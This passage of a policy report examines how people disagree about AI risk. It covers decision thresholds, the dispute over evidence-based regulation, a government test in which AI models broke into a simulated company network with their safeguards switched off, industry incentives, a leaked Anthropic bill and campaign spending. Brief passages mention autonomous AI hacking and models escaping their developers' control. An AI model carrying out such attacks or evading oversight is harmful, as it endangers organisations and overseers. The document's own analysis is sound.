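People who put the risk at 5% and people who put it at 20% want the same policy, so they could stop arguing about the number. People who put it at 0.5% disagree on policy with those who put it at 5%, even though their estimates are closer in percentage points.

The rule also implies that an official who refuses to act until a danger is 95% certain is treating action as 95% as bad as the harm itself. That might be defensible for a permanent ban on AI research, but it would be absurd for requiring companies to report accidents. How much proof to demand therefore depends on the policy as well as the danger.

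The rule fails in several common situations. The simplest is a policy that only partly works. If acting removes a tenth of the risk, it prevents a tenth of the expected loss. The threshold then rises to 10%, so people who put the risk at 5% now disagree with people who put it at 20% about whether to act.

A threshold rule is harder to apply when probabilities are poorly known. In the example based on Lohn's method in the section on shared words, the sceptical group's belief in a catastrophe was 0.05% and its plausibility about 50%. A threshold of 1% falls between those figures, so the rule gives no answer until someone decides how to treat ignorance.

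The rule also adds everyone's costs and losses together, although they may fall on different people. Suppose acting would cost a company 0.9 units and local residents 0.1, while the loss would be 1 unit for the company and 99 for the residents. Acting is then worthwhile for the company only if the probability of the loss is above 90%, but for the residents the threshold is about 0.1%. If both put the probability at 5%, they will still disagree about whether to act, and more evidence about the danger is unlikely to help.

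Finally, people may disagree about the size of the loss. Someone who counts all future generations might put it at a million instead of 100, which lowers the threshold for action to one in a million. Almost any story about a catastrophe could then justify action, including stories that call for opposite policies.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Governor Gavin Newsom called for rules "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained of "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in *A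 Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk.

Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They argue that companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure, so officials who wait for published findings will neglect some dangers altogether. They add that industries have used calls for more research to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. They also criticise the 2024 article for leaving out the business affiliations of five of its authors. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

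Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

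The decision rule partly supports them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that a technology is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 5% risk of losing 100. The overall risk is 0.5%, below the 1% at which paying 1 to prevent the loss would break even, so the official should not pay. But if a reporting rule would reveal which case is true, the official could pay only in the bad one. The expected cost would fall from 0.5 (doing nothing) to 0.1 (a 10% chance of paying 1), so the information is worth up to 0.4, even though paying without it is not worthwhile. The argument fails if the reports cost more than that or arrive after the damage.

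Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, but they don't measure it. Their historical examples are also all warnings that proved right. To find out how often waiting is a mistake, they would need to include false alarms.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The 2024 article applied its high standard of evidence only to highly committal policy. It also called for evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani and 19 co-authors went further in *Science* in 2025, arguing that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harms. The two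 sides still disagree about whether to impose substantive limits, such as a ban on releasing certain models, while the evidence is weak.

Officials face what the International AI Safety Report calls an evidence dilemma. They can act early on weak evidence, and perhaps burden a harmless technology, or wait for strong evidence that may come too late. In June 2026, for example, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), published on 22 September, reported that a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared. On 3 November experts had still not observed one (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that three weeks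 later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

If the NCSC's dating is right, the harm was under way for weeks before anyone could document it. But the same announcement also supports people who favour modest measures. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

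### Tracing disputes to their premises

Research could narrow the dispute over AI risk if opponents mostly disagree about how AI will behave, but not if they mostly disagree about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to find out which is more common by analysing 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-running interview series on technology and other subjects. The figures below come from the September 2026 version of the study.

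The team used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and then to break each argument into premises. A premise could be factual, predictive, causal (X leads to Y), evaluative (X is good or bad) or definitional. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. On extinction, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs.

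For each pair, the models first checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they identified the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root if it did not depend on another clash. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but their disagreement had three roots: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually, whether good AIs can stop rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant when a failure allows no second chance.

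The table compares the roots with the premises in the same arguments. The rest comes from rounding and from disagreements over definitions, which were rare in both debates.

| Type | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
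| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction and 86% of those about jobs. Values mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, which covered only extinction and jobs, reported in its abstract no significant disagreement on moral values, so how much values seem to matter depends partly on which risks researchers study. In the debate about companions, only 26% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% on extinction, so one person could accept both claims in most of the pairs about companions.

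The human checks covered only part of this procedure. Two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries and accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from them. The students worked from the summaries, which language models had written, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries left out. Nobody systematically checked the later steps, in which the models decided where two arguments conflicted and what type of conflict it was. On extinction, two models working separately found the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may share blind spots.

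Values may be undercounted too. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the models had to guess them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover unstated values, and that months of direct discussion between opposed experts in another project pointed to the same conclusion. But the guests mostly discussed what will happen, and arguments about what to do probably involve values more often. In the paper's example about jobs, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, yet half the roots of their disagreement are evaluative, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent government action. The guests are also a poor sample of regulators or the public.

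The study has no separate category for disputes over standards of evidence, so it can't show how common they are. For example, Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, described a specific way an AI could escape its operators. The models labelled this clash "factual", but Koçak and colleagues say it is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence".

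### The certainty trough

Standards of evidence may also depend on how close people are to the research. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed this in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Officials who supported the missile programme but did none of the testing were the most confident. Outsiders, such as advocates of bomber aircraft, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

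If AI follows the same pattern, the researchers who test models would be unsure what the results mean, the managers and customers who rely on those results would be most certain, and critics would distrust them. The warning by OpenAI's chief scientist about scaling at full speed seems to fit this pattern, but he is only one senior researcher, and he may have been confident about the danger itself.

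The surveys described earlier neither confirm nor refute MacKenzie's certainty trough. Most compared experts with the public, but testing the trough requires at least three groups. The Forecasting Research Institute did separate kinds of experts. However, neither its panel nor Field's survey tests MacKenzie's claim, which is about how sure people are, not what they predict or how much they worry. The British public's many "don't know" answers about copyright may reflect doubt among outsiders, or people may never have considered the question.

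A proper test would ask a model's testers, the managers who sell it and critics outside the company the same question about its safety. Each would answer with Lohn's belief and plausibility, which would show how sure they are.

### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its hardest test of AI hacking so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. In April, the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a planned 32-step attack in three of its ten attempts at an easier test. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

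GPT-6.2 Astra passed a UK cyber test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never passed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run. Some reports compared that time with the five months the institute had spent building the test network, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks.

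Twelve successes out of twelve put the model's success rate on this network above roughly 78%, with 95% confidence. They give no such figure for other networks, because the institute tested only one. The conditions also limit what the result means:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use, as it states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).
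- The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search.

Thesis9 also reports that the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test may be capable of more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a different test. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

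People with different standards of evidence would each ask for something more.

| Standard | What it would still ask |
|---|---|
| Documented harms | Have attackers used these models against real organisations, and what did the victims lose? |
| Laboratory tests | Do the models succeed against active defenders, on other networks, and with safeguards on? |
| Forecasts | When will models that anyone can download match this result, and how likely is a major attack by then? |
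| Theoretical arguments | Would a model attempt such an attack without instructions? |
| Historical base rates | How often have new hacking tools caused lasting damage before defenders adapted? |
| Legal proof | Who suffered a loss, did the model cause it, and who breached a duty? |
| Personal experience | What do security staff notice when such a model attacks their own network? |

Further laboratory work could answer only some of these questions. The institute plans separate tests for an outside attacker and one who already has some access, which would remove the doubt about the setup error. Those tests would not satisfy someone who won't be convinced until there is a real victim.

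OpenAI's standard is based on what a model can do and doesn't require evidence that it has harmed anyone. The company rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level, which placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought the model less dangerous. OpenAI later rated both models Critical, and the institute considers its own results consistent with that rating.

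The NCSC also acted without waiting for a victim, telling organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) to reassess their defences. Under the decision rule, this was an easy choice because better security costs little compared with a serious breach and also helps against human hackers. A law against releasing models with these capabilities would cost much more, so a legislator could reasonably support the NCSC's advice and still ask how the models perform with their safeguards on.

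## How incentives shape what each group says

OpenAI rated its own models "Critical" for hacking. Readers could take the rating as an honest warning or as an advertisement for the models' capabilities, and OpenAI benefits either way. Everyone else in the debate also has reasons to stress some dangers and play down others, whatever the evidence shows.

### What each group stands to gain

| Group | Possible gain from stressing danger | Possible gain from playing it down |
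|---|---|---|
| Executives | Attention, a name for carefulness, rules that rivals find harder to meet | Fewer rules, fewer lawsuits, calmer customers |
| Company employees | Influence over their employer and over policy | Job security, and shares that keep their value |
| Academics | Grants, press coverage, invitations to advise | Company money, access to models, jobs for their students |
| Officials | Credit for protecting voters, a larger role for their agency | Investment, and support from industry campaign groups |
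| Critics and campaign groups | Readers, members, donations | A reputation for moderation, access to companies |

Elected officials have incentives both to emphasize AI's dangers and to keep quiet about them. The state lawmakers who in September 2026 urged AI companies to slow down together wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all". The more serious the danger seems, the wiser their own AI safety laws look. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that a group backed by the White House adviser David Sacks planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. A legislator who believes a danger is real may therefore have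 a reason to keep quiet about it.

Academics often get money or access from one side of the debate. The 2024 article that demanded strong evidence before strict AI rules did not list the business affiliations of five of its authors. Field's survey of experts was connected to the other side, because the fellowship programme that paid for it also supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. Neither connection makes the work wrong, but readers need to know about such interests to allow for them.

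Critics need an audience. The newsletter writer Molly White asks her readers for subscriptions and tips. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that rich industries wasted their money, which many of those readers presumably enjoy learning. But campaign spending and election results are public, so a reader who suspects her of flattering subscribers can check her claims.

### Marketing, capture, or sincere warning

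Executives who warn about AI are commonly accused of boasting about their products' power through frightening claims, and of seeking regulatory capture. When Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory tests of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would face both accusations. Quartz similarly wrote that another of his essays, which uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, "also reads as a positioning statement".

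Defenders such as the blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, note that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still makes them now that Anthropic leads. He was therefore warning of the dangers before he had a lead to protect. But this doesn't rule out self-interest, because rules that slow the leader also help whoever is behind.

A better reply is that Anthropic has backed laws it would have to obey itself. Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He thought California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He then drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. After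 California passed a milder law, SB 53, Anthropic pushed for stronger ones in five other states, and Amodei believes it played a key part in passing one in Illinois.

Amodei's post persuaded few of his opponents. One user asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and concluded that everything Amodei did was meant to win control over who can develop AI. A company can help write strict laws out of sincere concern or a wish for control, so its help doesn't show which motive it has. Cases where the two motives would lead to different behaviour are more telling. A company that wanted protection from rivals would favour costs that small firms can't bear but resist limits on its own best models, while one that believed its warnings would accept those limits too.

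### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

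Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Both would have independent evaluators assess companies for catastrophic risks, and both would override state laws on the most advanced models. Hashim objected to four features of Anthropic's version:

- **Evaluators.** They could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard. AI companies could also pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
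- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noticed that nothing told it to consider the harm of failing to block.
- **State powers.** State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of a catastrophic risk.
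- **Updating.** The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But he concluded that Anthropic's commercial interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic may fear the government. Hashim himself describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". A court that owes officials no deference would protect a company from vindictive officials as well as diligent ones. This fear is still self-interested, but a company could have it and also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous.

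Anthropic's explanations of its leaked draft bill are not very consistent. In October a spokesperson said that the draft represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework into legislative language for a few offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. In December Amodei wrote that the text was not even a first draft, and that he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. He took responsibility for its mistakes.

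In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied to Cimino that people who circulate a bill want what is in it. Anthropic also asked for less in the draft than Amodei did in public. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly. Cimino said such ideas were too new for Anthropic to have worked out whether they could become policy language. That is plausible for a limit on the pace of research, but it doesn't explain why the draft made it so hard to block an existing danger.

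Some critics accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to crush smaller rivals, and others accuse it of seeking weak rules to protect itself. The term "regulatory capture" covers both accusations, so it would fit any bill Anthropic could have written and doesn't explain the one it did write. Bullock's complaint about evaluators is more useful because Bullock names a clause, says who would benefit and predicts what would happen.

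### What employees risk by speaking

Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they have salaries, shares and legal agreements to lose. In 2024 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. Soon afterwards, in June, current and former employees of several companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked companies to commit to four principles, which AI for Less Suffering summarises:

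- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- an anonymous way to report concerns internally;
- a culture that lets staff criticise the company to regulators and the public;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Two years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government, rather than their employers, for tools to slow AI development. Their statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than people can learn to understand or control the systems. The statement's site listed 1,171 signers on 29 July 2026. The highest count since then is about 1,337, reported in the newsletter *Import AI 467* by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement.

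A copy of the list saved the day before by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the employers of the first 1,134 signers.

| Employer | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google employs many times more people than Anthropic, so the difference in sign-up rates is far larger than it looks in the table. Anthropic's employees may worry more, having chosen a company that presents itself as careful. Signing is also safer when the chief executive has signed. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, and some of them presumably expected trouble at work.

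The companies risked little with the statement, since it commits none of them to anything. According to its text, this is because rivalry strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple example, two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both would score higher if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

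An executive in that position can sincerely ask for a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. An executive with no wish to slow down could say the same thing, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is sincere.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Political spending is harder to fake than stated concern. In the 2026 midterms, much of it came through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. The largest one focused on AI, Leading the Future, wants faster development and lighter regulation. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million, nearly all of the total. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that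 Andreessen and Horowitz had added another $25 million by April.

Brockman's donations seem at odds with his company's public position. OpenAI responded to the employees' statement by saying that the world might at some point need to pace AI development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). But Brockman gave his own money, and an executive may disagree with his employer's statement. A person could also want an international agreement on pace and still oppose state laws, which are a large part of what Leading the Future is fighting.

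The main group on the other side, Public First, also depends on an AI company. In February, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). Voters who saw a Public First advertisement were therefore hearing partly from a company with its own stake in the rules. Safety groups that rely on Anthropic's money might hesitate to criticise it. Yet safety advocates made some of the harshest attacks on the leaked bill, so the funding had not stopped everyone in the movement from speaking out.

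The gap between the two sides was smaller in spending than in fundraising. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a website whose title is openly critical of the industry, counted $26.3 million in independent spending by Leading the Future's network and $18.9 million by Public First's up to 22 June. Independent spending pays for things like advertisements that a group runs without coordinating with a candidate. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in reserve at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

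Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost his primary, and other ambitious legislators almost certainly noticed the political risk of writing such a bill, though Bores himself said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

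The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Secrecy of this kind harms the debate more than large donations from known donors do, because people can't account for an interest they don't know about. Nonprofits such as Public First Action can also usually keep their donors secret.

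Both sides then exaggerated what the results meant. White found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million and that their candidates won every safe race, but that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But The Intercept had found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Republicans of all kinds lost that year. Public First also has donors who want to hear that their money worked.

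### How much a biased speaker can convey

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that a speaker loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. The model shows how a speaker's interests limit what a listener can learn. It is only an illustration here, because nobody can measure its quantities for a real AI company.

Suppose a company advises an official about a new AI model.

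- The danger, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The company knows *d* and the official does not.
- The company sends a message, and the official then decides how strict the rules should be, *s*.
- The official's loss is (*s* − *d*)², so the official wants *s* to equal *d*.
- The company's loss is (*s* − *d* − *b*)², so it wants *s* to equal *d* + *b*. The number *b* is its bias. Here the company wants stricter rules than the official does, perhaps because its rivals would struggle to meet them. A company that wants laxer rules gives the mirror image.

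A company that wants an official to overestimate a danger can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose it wants the official's estimate to be 0.05 above the true level. If the true level is 0.40 and the official believes whatever the company reports, the company will report 0.45. An official who knows the company adds 0.05 will subtract it, and the company will then add more.

Rough categories can get honest reports, because moving up a whole category may overshoot what the company wants. Suppose the messages divide the scale into ranges, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and the official sets *s* at the middle of the range the company names. A company on the boundary between two ranges must be equally happy with either message. Otherwise companies just to one side of the boundary would name the wrong range.

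Let the range below the boundary have length *L* and the range above it length *M*. Their midpoints are *d* − *L*/2 and *d* + *M*/2, and the point halfway between those is *d* + (*M* − *L*)/4. The company is indifferent when that point is its ideal, *d* + *b*. Therefore

*M* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, the lowest of length *L*, the total length is *NL* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total has to be 1 and *L* has to be above zero, so *N* ranges are possible only if

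2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

| Bias *b* | Largest *N* that fits | One more would give | Distinguishable messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 (0.84) | 1.12 | Seven |
| 0.05 | 3 (0.60) | 1.20 | Three |
| 0.25 | 1 (0) | 1.00 | One, so no information |

At a bias of 0.05, the three ranges run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. "High" covers more than half the scale, so the official learns little from it. "Low" is much more precise, because a company that wants strict rules has little reason to say it falsely. For a company that wants lax rules, the precise message would be "high", at the dangerous end of the scale. This supports the idea that a warning against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight. But to apply it, the listener has to know whether the speaker would benefit from strict or lax rules, and people dispute this about Anthropic.

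The formula gives the most that a listener can learn. Whatever the bias, another possible outcome is that the official ignores every message and the company, expecting this, says nothing informative. People who dismiss everything a company says as public relations can therefore help cause the uninformative statements they complain about.

### Audits, liability and costly promises

An audit changes the model because the company can no longer lie for free. If the official believed exact reports, a company could cut its loss from *b*² to zero at best by exaggerating. Suppose an auditor catches a false report with probability *q*, and the company then pays a fine *F*. Telling the truth is worthwhile if

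*qF* > *b*².

When the speaker's bias was 0.25, cheap talk, meaning claims that carry no penalty if false, conveyed no information. If auditors caught one in four false reports, a fine above 0.25, in the same units as the losses, would make exact reports credible.

This assumes that the company can't influence the auditor, which is why Bullock's objection to the leaked bill matters. Amodei has also argued for outside checks. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. She grades companies on their documentation and readily admits that the sentence helps her argument.

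Liability makes a company pay after someone is harmed. It discourages companies from hiding known dangers, but it can also discourage them from looking for dangers, since their own tests may later be used as evidence against them.

A company may face a lawsuit for concealing an important risk from investors, but seldom for listing one that never materialises, so its lawyers tend to list everything in its securities filings. If a company's lobbyists call a danger remote while its filing warns investors about it, a legislator should ask about the contradiction, although the filing alone doesn't show that the company thinks the danger is likely.

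A costly promise is evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company that didn't care would refuse to pay for it. If a reputation for carefulness is worth $50 million to a company, for example, a promise that costs $10 million is worth making whether or not the company cares.

By that standard, Anthropic's latest commitment is weak evidence. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Under that promise, Anthropic could still sell the model during the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little it offered. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of models separate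 the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has spent months working on plans for a slowdown, so it too has an interest in whether one is needed.

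Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also revealed a delay in training. A past delay is better evidence than a promise if outsiders can confirm it and caution was the reason for it.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. If the developer would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones, the official's estimate should rise to about 14% (0.09 / 0.63). If the developer would warn equally often in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10% because the warning provides no evidence of danger.

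If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of danger before a developer warns of it, the warning should lower that estimate only if the developer is more likely to warn when there is no danger. Critics who show that a company profits from fear have usually shown that its warnings are weak evidence, but not that the danger is small. Likewise, a company that points to a campaigner's donors gives people a reason to check the campaigner's figures, but no reason to believe the opposite.

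People can often check what a group says without knowing its motives. Calvin could see from Anthropic's draft bill what the court would have to consider before it could stop a model, without knowing why Anthropic wrote the bill.

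## How experts picture the public and which messages work

A warning's success depends on its audience as well as on the speaker's motives, and experts often misjudge that audience. A common mistake is the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it and that more information would end their distrust. An executive who believes this might respond to a vote against a data centre with leaflets on how AI works, which would change few minds if the voters were objecting to the company.

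### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills in May 1986. In June the government banned farmers there from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

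The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described their dealings with government scientists in a 1992 article, "Misunderstood Misunderstanding". The scientists had expected the caesium to bind to the soil and stay out of the grass, as it does in lowland clay. It didn't bind in the acid peat of the hills, so the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would help. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned, and the scientists eventually gave up the experiment.

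The farmers also suspected that Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, was a source of the contamination. Scientists assured them that it came from Chernobyl, but later attributed only about half of it to the accident there, according to Wynne. The farmers knew less physics than the scientists, but their distrust came from watching confident experts make mistakes about land and animals that the farmers knew well, so teaching them about caesium would not have removed it.

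One community's experience can't show how often the public is right. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two other sociologists of science, argued in 2002 that the farmers were specialists without formal qualifications. On that reading, Wynne showed that officials ignored the relevant experts, and people without the farmers' experience would have had little to add. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a benefits caseworker who has seen how the office's software treats unusual claims.

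### Scientific knowledge and attitudes

In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science, even after the team allowed for differences such as age and education. The correlation was about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. However, the surveys mostly tested textbook facts, and knowledge of a particular technology may matter more. Some of the correlation may also exist because people who already like science learn more about it.

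In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported stronger evidence against the deficit model. They measured the scientific literacy and numeracy of 1,540 American adults and asked how much risk climate change posed. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried on average, and the gap between people with opposed cultural outlooks was widest among the highest scorers. If ignorance explained the dispute, the highest scorers should have been the most worried and the most united.

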